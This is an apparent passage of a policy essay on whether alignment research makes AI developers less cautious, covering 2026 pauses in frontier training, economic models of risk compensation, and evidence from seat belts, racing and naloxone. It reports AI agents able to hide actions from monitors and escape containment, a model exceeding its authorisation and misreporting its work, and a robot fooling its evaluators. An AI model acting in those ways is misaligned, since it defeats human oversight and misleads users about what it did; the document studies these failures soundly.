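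One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

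These repairs improved the containment around the models but did not make a model less inclined to escape. OpenAI could therefore regard the danger as reduced and resume training without any progress on alignment. Leaving alignment unsolved may not keep developers cautious, because better containment can also calm their fear, and withholding alignment research would not stop a company from patching its network.

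### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

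This delay supports the halt assumption better than any other in 2026. OpenAI found an alignment fault that it could understand and did not release the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The original release was planned for some time in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. They would presumably have waited even longer if the fault had been harder to deal with.

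A purely commercial motive could have led to the same decision, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is a bad product whether or not anyone fears it.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that the concern was narrow, since a specific fault in the model's conduct was enough to stop a release but a high rating for dangerous capabilities was not. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biological and chemical risk. It was also the company's first public model to be rated "high" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

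### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown itself.

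Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed one, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Earlier in the year, however, Anthropic had loosened its own commitments. Its safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company reasons this way when it fears the danger but expects its rivals to carry on.

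In November, though, Anthropic slowed down alone. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

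Anthropic took other steps at the same time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of the company's engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

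This is better evidence of fear than anything OpenAI did, because no public embarrassment forced it. Reputation may still have played a part. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the essay appeared, and a company that markets itself as careful benefits from being seen to take care. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, suspected a commercial motive behind Amodei's proposals for legislation. He called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose costs large companies can absorb and small ones can't. That motive may explain why a large developer would ask for regulation, but not why it would delay its own next model by six weeks.

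Amodei called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A lack of alignment progress could therefore, in principle, lead the company to halt development. But Anthropic slowed down in November because it expected alignment and security work to make progress in the time available, which is also what makes a delay worthwhile in Gan's model.

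Some employees of AI companies were more frightened than their employers' policies suggested. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

The same column quotes a memo that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published on the day of Amodei's second essay. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each further step. They warned that even perfectly aligned AI might be "vastly beyond our understanding" and so beyond control. Anyone who holds this view has a reason for caution that progress on alignment would not remove. If the view is sincere and widely shared, alignment research reduces caution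 less than people who argue for holding it back assume.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping agreed in September to open talks on advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new forum would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

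US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the talks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete for supremacy.

The two presidents met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They still disagreed on regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate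 on safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* gives a fuller account of Trump's speech, in which he rejected anything that might control or restrain the technology but acknowledged that it had some bad elements and called for care in managing them.

Fear of accidents has evidently got the two governments talking, but none of the reported agreements limits how fast either country advances. News of an accident abroad might frighten a government, but the alert channel would not show whether its rival had slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, that is the information rivals most need.

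In the United States, the main response has been a voluntary accord that the White House and six technology companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines the parties set on 3 December. By 31 December, the companies are to hire an external auditor and announce how they will monitor whether their models gain access to systems in unexpected ways. Independent board committees should review compliance by the end of January 2027. These measures respond fairly directly to the summer's breaches, but a company can meet them all without slowing training. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

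### Danger and rivalry in an experiment

The events of 2026 cannot show how much the danger itself slowed anyone, because competition was intensifying at the same time. An experiment can hold competition fixed and change only the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this with 338 paired participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved the player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer the setback. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

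The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% chance of a setback after winning or tying.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference between the groups, and players chose Unsafe often in all three. A player's general appetite for risk, which they measured separately, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

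The rival's behaviour mattered much more. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, going by the study's regression coefficients. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the regression that accounts for first-round choices, each further step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe. That result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant in the version that leaves out first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, by contrast, the coefficients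 suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more risk-taking. All these patterns are also provisional because the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had found nothing.

The danger did have some effect, as Fernández Domingos and Han say, and the 10% group's behaviour differed more from that of the other two groups than those two differed from each other. Perhaps people respond when a risk goes from slight to serious, but respond little more when it goes from serious to extreme. If AI developers respond the same way, holding back alignment research would do little to make those who already think the risk is serious more cautious.

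In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had it, so a careful player was safe whatever the rival did. A loss of control over AI, however, would harm everyone, no matter how careful they had been. AI developers therefore have less reason than the players to be careful alone and more reason to reach an agreement, which the experiment did not allow. The experiment still supports the modest conclusion that people in a race pay at least as much attention to each other as to the danger. The researchers recommend reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, and their results fit that advice better than they fit a plan to keep everyone frightened.

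### How long the restraint lasted and what it covered

Fear has slowed the leading developers for days or weeks at a time but has not yet stopped any of them. OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days, and each affected different work. Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest with a stated length, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the progress by January.

How much a six-week delay matters depends on the size of the company's lead. If the gap between two American laboratories is three months, Anthropic's delay uses up almost half of it, while OpenAI's 11 days in September would use up about an eighth. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so six weeks is at least an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The actual loss is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and will make up part of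 the time.

Anthropic has been less strict about using AI to build better AI. It now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help create its successors, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

Developers also stopped only when a system had visibly escaped or a test showed that it would exceed its instructions. They resumed once they had repaired that particular fault or built stronger barriers around it. The summer's breaches were warning signs, the kind of visible but survivable failure that some people would slow alignment research to preserve. The breaches led to pauses, but OpenAI released a new flagship model within seven weeks of announcing the worst breach.

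## How much of a safety gain is spent on going faster

When alignment research makes AI systems safer, a developer can keep to its plans and enjoy the lower risk, or use some of the gain to build and release more powerful systems sooner. The argument for slowing the research depends on developers using much of the gain to go faster. For the research to leave everyone in more danger, going faster must add more risk than the research removes. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of when a rational developer would speed up that much. The model has only one developer, so it separates this effect from the pressure of a race.

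### One developer's choice

People outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely it deploys it. C = 0 stands for the most capable AI that carries no risk at all. Above that level, deployment either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

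P = exp(−C/S),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If S doubles, the developer can double C without changing the risk.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth C + k. The number k measures how much better the developer thinks life without risky AI is than a catastrophe. Trammell defines a unit of capability as whatever adds one unit of value for the developer, which is why C enters so simply. The developer's expected value is then

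exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Raising C increases the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer gains by raising C as long as the first rate is larger, so its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. When this best choice is above zero, the chance of survival is exp(−1 + k/S).

| Safety work S | C chosen if k = 1 | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = −1 |
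|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 37% | 33% |

A developer with k = 0 thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. It uses the whole safety gain to increase capability, so the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work others do. A developer with k = −1 thinks life without AI is even worse than a catastrophe. In that case safety work raises the chance of survival, but from a very low starting point. Trammell presumes that most developers have a positive k, in which case safety work lowers the chance of survival.

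If S rises from 2 to 4 with k = 1, the developer's chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78% if it stayed at C = 1. Instead it moves to C = 3, and its chance of survival falls to 47%. It accepts the lower chance because survival is now worth twice as much to it. Its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas staying at C = 1 would have raised it only to 1.56. More safety work can never lower the developer's expected value, because it could always keep its old plans at a lower risk.

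### Restraint has to exist before anyone can lose it

The table assumes that a developer can always get more value from more capability. But a developer has a limited number of chips and researchers, and at some point a bigger or faster release costs more than it brings in. Trammell therefore also caps C. With a cap of 1 and k = 1, the developer reaches full speed at S = 2 and cannot go any faster.

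| Safety work S | C chosen | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% |

The chance of survival now falls and then recovers as S rises. Up to S = 2, safety work removes a restraint on the developer's speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond that, the developer is already going as fast as it can, so further safety work only raises the chance of survival. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer aircraft would crash. Once people were flying routinely, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash.

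Heroin is his example of something far below its cap. Its dangers put most people off. He thinks that if it became as safe as alcohol, many more people would use it, and it might kill more people than alcohol does now.

He finds the sudden switch at S = 2 implausible. Near full speed, the last bit of capability is worth almost nothing to the developer, so even a small risk should make it stop slightly short. A safety gain would then always make the developer go slightly faster.

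So alignment research can backfire only where fear is already holding somebody back. One reader doubted that AI developers were showing "meaningful restraint" in 2024, meaning that they were holding back a lot from what they might achieve if safety didn't worry them. The reader thought they might never do so, in which case safety work is straightforwardly good. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time, but guessed that there might well be later. Once developers can build systems that could bring a utopia but also carry a large risk, fear might keep them far below full speed, and risk compensation would then be strong.

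The pauses of 2026 suggest that some restraint now exists. But a developer that waits a few weeks before training its next model is still much closer to full speed than to C = 0, so alignment research can't reduce its caution by much.

The same reader added that in a world where everyone is restrained, the main danger would come from whichever developer saw the least risk and pressed ahead. Much technical safety research makes such an outlier less likely, the reader argued, because it helps people agree on how large the risks are. Trammell welcomed the point, since his worry was about work that makes systems safer, and work that measures their danger doesn't have the same effect.

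### Safety at high and low capability

Another reader objected to the shape of the survival formula because some useful AI clearly poses no risk of catastrophe. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the top of that safe range. He also tried a formula in which risk starts flat and then climbs, P = 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the developer again uses the whole safety gain to go faster, and survival stays at two thirds. With k = 1, the chance of survival falls from 89% at S = 1 to 80% at S = 5. Safety work still backfires, but much more mildly than in the first table, so the effect sizes in that table shouldn't be read as estimates.

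It matters more which systems the safety work protects. In both formulas, it protects reckless developers as well as modest ones. Suppose the developer has k = 1 and can choose only between C = 1 and C = 3. At S = 2, survival is 61% at the lower level and 22% at the higher one, and the developer prefers the lower. Doubling S raises these figures to 78% and 47%, and the developer switches to the higher level. But if the new research raised survival at C = 1 to 78% and did nothing for C = 3, the developer would stay at C = 1 and everyone would be safer. Trammell therefore prefers, other things being equal, work that protects only the systems developers would have deployed anyway over work that also protects those they were too afraid to deploy. He grants that there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems.

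### Delays and the developer's own safety work

Developers also take time to adjust. A new method makes existing systems safer as soon as a developer adopts it, while a more ambitious system may take months or years to build. The chance of an accident is lower in the meantime, and a long enough lag may make the gain worth having even if risk compensation eventually cancels it. The lag also makes risk compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no rush to deploy a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect.

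A developer that gets safety work from outsiders may also respond by doing less of its own, so that total safety work rises by less than the outsiders contributed. Trammell calls this crowding out and sets it aside to study speed alone. A complete account would have to add the two effects.

Anything that makes a developer more capable can also lead it to put more resources into safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this effect for a developer that shares its critics' concern about risk but must hurry because of a competitor. The effect occurs if each extra bit of progress is worth less to the developer than the last. Redwood Research expects it to be weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

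### Overrated progress

The results so far assume that the developer knows exactly how safe its systems are. Trammell also considers a developer that always thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1, survival is 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4, compared with 61% and 47% for a developer that judges correctly. The overconfident developer takes far more risk, but safety work still changes its behaviour in the same direction.

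The harm is greatest when people overrate a particular advance. Suppose again that k = 1, capability has no cap, and the developer starts at S = 2 with an accurate view and a 61% chance of survival. Researchers then announce some progress.

| Real S afterwards | S the developer believes in | C chosen | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% |

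In the top row, the research improves safety but the developer doesn't notice, so it doesn't speed up. Trammell doubts that researchers could arrange this deliberately, because a developer has to know about a method before it can use it. In the bottom row, the method doesn't improve safety but convinces the developer that safety has doubled. This is much more dangerous than a method that really doubles safety, because the developer speeds up by the same amount without the safety gain.

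With a cap of 1, the developer would choose C = 1 in every row, whatever it believed. Overestimating progress also does harm only where fear was restraining someone.

One reader concluded that safety researchers should say so when a project has achieved less than people think. Unlike withholding a working method, this does not reduce actual safety.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the false sense of security problem. In one of their examples, a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A developer could make the same mistake about a much more powerful system, especially if the system was trying to pass its tests.

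A safety method that works on current systems can also mislead people about whether it will work on more capable ones. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was visibly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have avoided much of this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, an existing method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the method might not have worked on more capable systems. The episode made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. It is about the strongest example in favor of leaving a fault in place, and it involves a chatbot that could do hardly any damage.

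People outside the company may also misjudge safety. Redwood Research points out that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public tends to adopt the measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Such a developer might therefore gain speed from a safety measure that merely looks good, but not from a better one that nobody outside understands. Trammell's formulas don't cover this case, because the developer in his model responds to its own estimate of the risk.

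### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer willingly accepts the lower chance of survival. The result is bad for everyone else only if their values differ from the developer's. Guest and colleagues build their "dangerous valley problem" on this difference. At very low alignment, even a selfish developer keeps its system off the market, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. At very high alignment, the developer deploys the system and accidents are unlikely. The valley is the range in between, where the system is safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it but still too dangerous for the public.

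Trammell's capped model can show how wide such a valley might be. Suppose the developer values what it already has at k = 1 and the public at k = 10, perhaps because only the public counts future generations, and full deployment adds 1 for both. Deployment would double what the developer has, so it would accept up to a 50% chance of catastrophe to deploy. The public would add only 1 to its 10, so it should accept at most a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%. The developer begins to deploy once S exceeds 1, but the public is better off with deployment only when S is above about 10.5.

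On these invented numbers, alignment research that raised S from 1 to 2 would be disastrous for the public. But the developer reaches full speed at S = 2, so every further advance raises the public's chance of survival, and stopping the research at that point would leave that chance at its lowest. The case for holding back therefore depends on developers not having deployed yet, or on the research being likely to stall before the chance of survival recovers.

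A developer that overestimates how well its alignment methods work can also enter the valley without knowing it. The same problem can arise before deployment, since a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous during training.

Guest and colleagues don't suggest withholding research as a remedy for the valley. They want governments to license risky systems, because a regulator's interests may be closer to the public's than a company's are. They also propose a "windfall clause", under which developers share out profits above some very high level, and measures to restrict access to large amounts of computing power and make trained models harder to steal. They consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect such measures to deal with most of its side effects. In a rough ranking of four ways alignment work might do harm, which they don't claim is rigorous, they place the valley third,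 below the false sense of security.

### Several developers at once

A rival gives each developer another reason to trade a safety gain for better performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this trade-off. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains their results and describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build something more powerful and outdo the others.

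This model also has a limit on speed, called the performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so better safety methods always reduce the risk they pose. With more careful companies, small improvements may not reduce the risk at all, and only a large one is sure to. Safety research might also push the boundary outwards by making new technology possible. Modeling Cooperation would then expect some risk compensation even from companies at the boundary, though probably less than from careful ones.

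Modeling Cooperation disagrees with Trammell about when a safety improvement can raise the total risk. In its model, this can happen only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in one particular way. It considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. Trammell, whose main formula assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability, expects the total risk to rise whenever a developer has a positive k and is far below full speed. But he too thinks risk compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because developers are often close to full speed and take time to adjust.

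### Two states and a risky technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the total risk can rise in a race between two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the strongest version of the technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting is attractive because a state may master the technology and then be able to deploy it without risk.

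In one of the paper's examples, a disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's by 0.3. Each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level of knowledge, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. With these numbers, the model gives the following results for different levels of danger in the strongest version.

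| Risk of the strongest version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | waits | waits | weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | weaker version | waits | strongest version | 9% |
| 16% | strongest version | strongest version | strongest version | 17% |
| 10% | strongest version | strongest version | strongest version | 11% |

Research that cuts the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because both states stop waiting. They can't become any less cautious after that, so a further cut to 10% makes everyone safer, though still not as safe as at the start. The jumps are so large partly because states have only three options, so a slight change in risk can make them switch from one to another. Each row shows the safest outcome that the states could sustain, and real rivals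 might do worse.

If the harm from losing is 0.6 instead, both states deploy the strongest version even when it is considerably more dangerous. Safety research then reduces the total risk over a wider range. So safety research is more likely to backfire between rivals who could tolerate each other's victory, since they would otherwise be more cautious. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until these are good enough to reduce the risk substantially.

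### What developers do with extra resources

Giving developers more resources can also improve safety, but it doesn't always. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. The result depends on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful. They measure this with θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1.

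For example, suppose a developer starts with an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, then doubles the computing power it spends on each. With θ = 0.5, that chance rises to about 83%. With θ = 2, it falls to about 74%, even though the developer has doubled its spending on safety.

Developers in this model may also disagree about how hard safety is. One that believes safety is easy sees less need to invest in it, so overrating safety progress can do harm this way too. Helping a developer that takes the difficulty much more seriously than its rivals typically makes the race safer, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes the race more dangerous. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can then be safe and still win.

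*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Fear is not holding these firms back, so alignment research would do little to make them more willing to race.

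None of these models was built to measure how much of a safety gain real developers would give up to go faster. Gan's scenario of three racing laboratories is only an illustration too, but it shows what more safety work might achieve while the race goes on. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6% if a rule makes every laboratory devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, but leaves each free to choose how much to put into capability research. With a common rule on capability research as well, the chance would be 4.1%.

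## What happened in other fields when a danger was reduced

In a 2024 forum exchange about AI safety, one participant observed that people in other safety fields had mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced the absolute risk. If risk compensation were a good reason to avoid safety work, the participant argued, it would have counted against most past safety work, which seemed clearly wrong. The participant bet that nobody had thought much about it before putting seat belts in cars, but admitted to not having checked, though economists have argued about seat belts for half a century.

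### Seat belts and careless driving

In the second half of the 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windshields, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that without these devices, annual highway deaths would be 20% higher. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. Fewer car occupants were dying, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were, and there were more non-fatal accidents. He attributed this to risk compensation.

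Critics objected that Peltzman's totals mixed cars with motorcycles, and that the benefit reappeared when this was corrected. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used figures over time and found some offset, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. In a later interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still holds that regulation provokes an offsetting response, and says his critics dispute only its size.

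One way to measure whether seat belts make drivers careless, and by how much, is to count deaths among people who are not in cars. A seat belt cannot save a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise as more drivers wear them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful in a simple comparison, so the study used only the changes in belt use that new laws had brought about.

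Seat belt use clearly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government had expected. Careless driving might explain part of the gap, but so might the fact that cautious people are more likely to obey a seat belt law and less likely to crash.

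Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer occupant deaths. Most of their estimates again show no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, several estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state strengthened its law, as Peltzman would predict. This test could easily miss a small offset, because only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year in Cohen and Einav's data, compared with 35,000 inside them.

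More aggressive driving may have cancelled the modest benefits of airbags and antilock brakes. Fred Mannering and his colleagues reached that conclusion after studying more than 1,300 drivers in Washington state between 1992 and 1996, according to HealthDay's *Car Safety Improvements May Not Be Working* (2006).

Over the long run, though, driving has become far safer. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, credits its own standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. NHTSA also estimates that the average vehicle of 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than one of the late 1950s. The actual death rate of occupants fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, according to *Safety+Health* magazine's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*. On these figures, safer vehicles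 alone would have cut the death rate by only 56%, so other changes, including those in driving habits, must on balance have lowered it further, even though some drivers may well have become more careless.

### Racing drivers

Ordinary traffic is hard to study because roads, weather and drivers all vary. Russell Sobel studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, because he could watch the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer, as he explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) found strong evidence that drivers offset safety improvements by driving more recklessly. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), reckless driving rose by about 2% when cars became 10% safer, which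 was not enough to increase injuries. Five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars improved.

Andrew Maness later examined 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that the same 10% gain increased recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014).

If "10% safer" means a 10% lower chance of injury in each accident, and accidents increase in proportion to recklessness, then injuries fall by 8.2% using Sobel and Nesbit's estimate and by 6.6% using Maness's highest estimate. More reckless driving therefore offsets roughly a fifth to a third of the safety gain.

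Protecting one group sometimes increased the risk to another. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examwined a rule that made racing drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. According to two other economists' summary of the study, quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. Pope and Tollison found that spectators and pit crews were in more danger as a result.

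Formula One is the worst example of people responding to safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* finds that the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so the drivers' extra risk-taking offset the whole gain.

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) suggests why racing drivers might offset more of a safety improvement than commuters. Going slightly faster may win a race, but even driving as if crashes were harmless gets a commuter home only a few minutes earlier. AI developers who believe that a small lead decides the market have a racing driver's incentives, so the NASCAR figures are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the seat belt studies.

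### A spike on the steering wheel

In Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, Richard McKenzie recalls his former teacher, the economist Gordon Tullock, interrupting a faculty discussion of car safety rules at Virginia Tech in the early 1970s. Tullock told his colleagues that they had it wrong. He said the government should fit a dagger to the centre of every steering wheel, with its tip an inch from the driver's chest, and then nobody would take risks.

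One of the economists replied that a driver about to hit a pedestrian would now press the accelerator, because braking would throw him forward and hitting the pedestrian at speed would hardly jolt the car. Tullock retreated to the narrower claim that safer cars should lead to more pedestrian deaths.

Tullock's dagger relies entirely on fear, and it would probably make most people drive very slowly. But it works only on drivers who can see the dagger and believe that it is sharp, and it also kills careful drivers when somebody else runs into them. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a loss of control over one company's system could harm everybody else too. The colleague's objection also applies, since a frightened person looks for the easiest way to protect himself, which may not be the safest way for others.

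### Naloxone and opioid overdoses

The drug naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if given in time. American states passed laws, mostly in the 2010s, that made it easier for drug users and their families to obtain. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) compared states with such laws to states that had not yet passed them. It found more opioid-related emergency visits and theft after the laws passed, but no overall reduction in deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%.

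They proposed two mechanisms. Some people might use opioids more riskily because an overdose had become less likely to kill them, which would be risk compensation. Others might survive an overdose, continue to use opioids and overdose again. The second group would add to emergency visits and thefts even if nobody became more reckless, so readers can't tell from those figures how much risk compensation there was.

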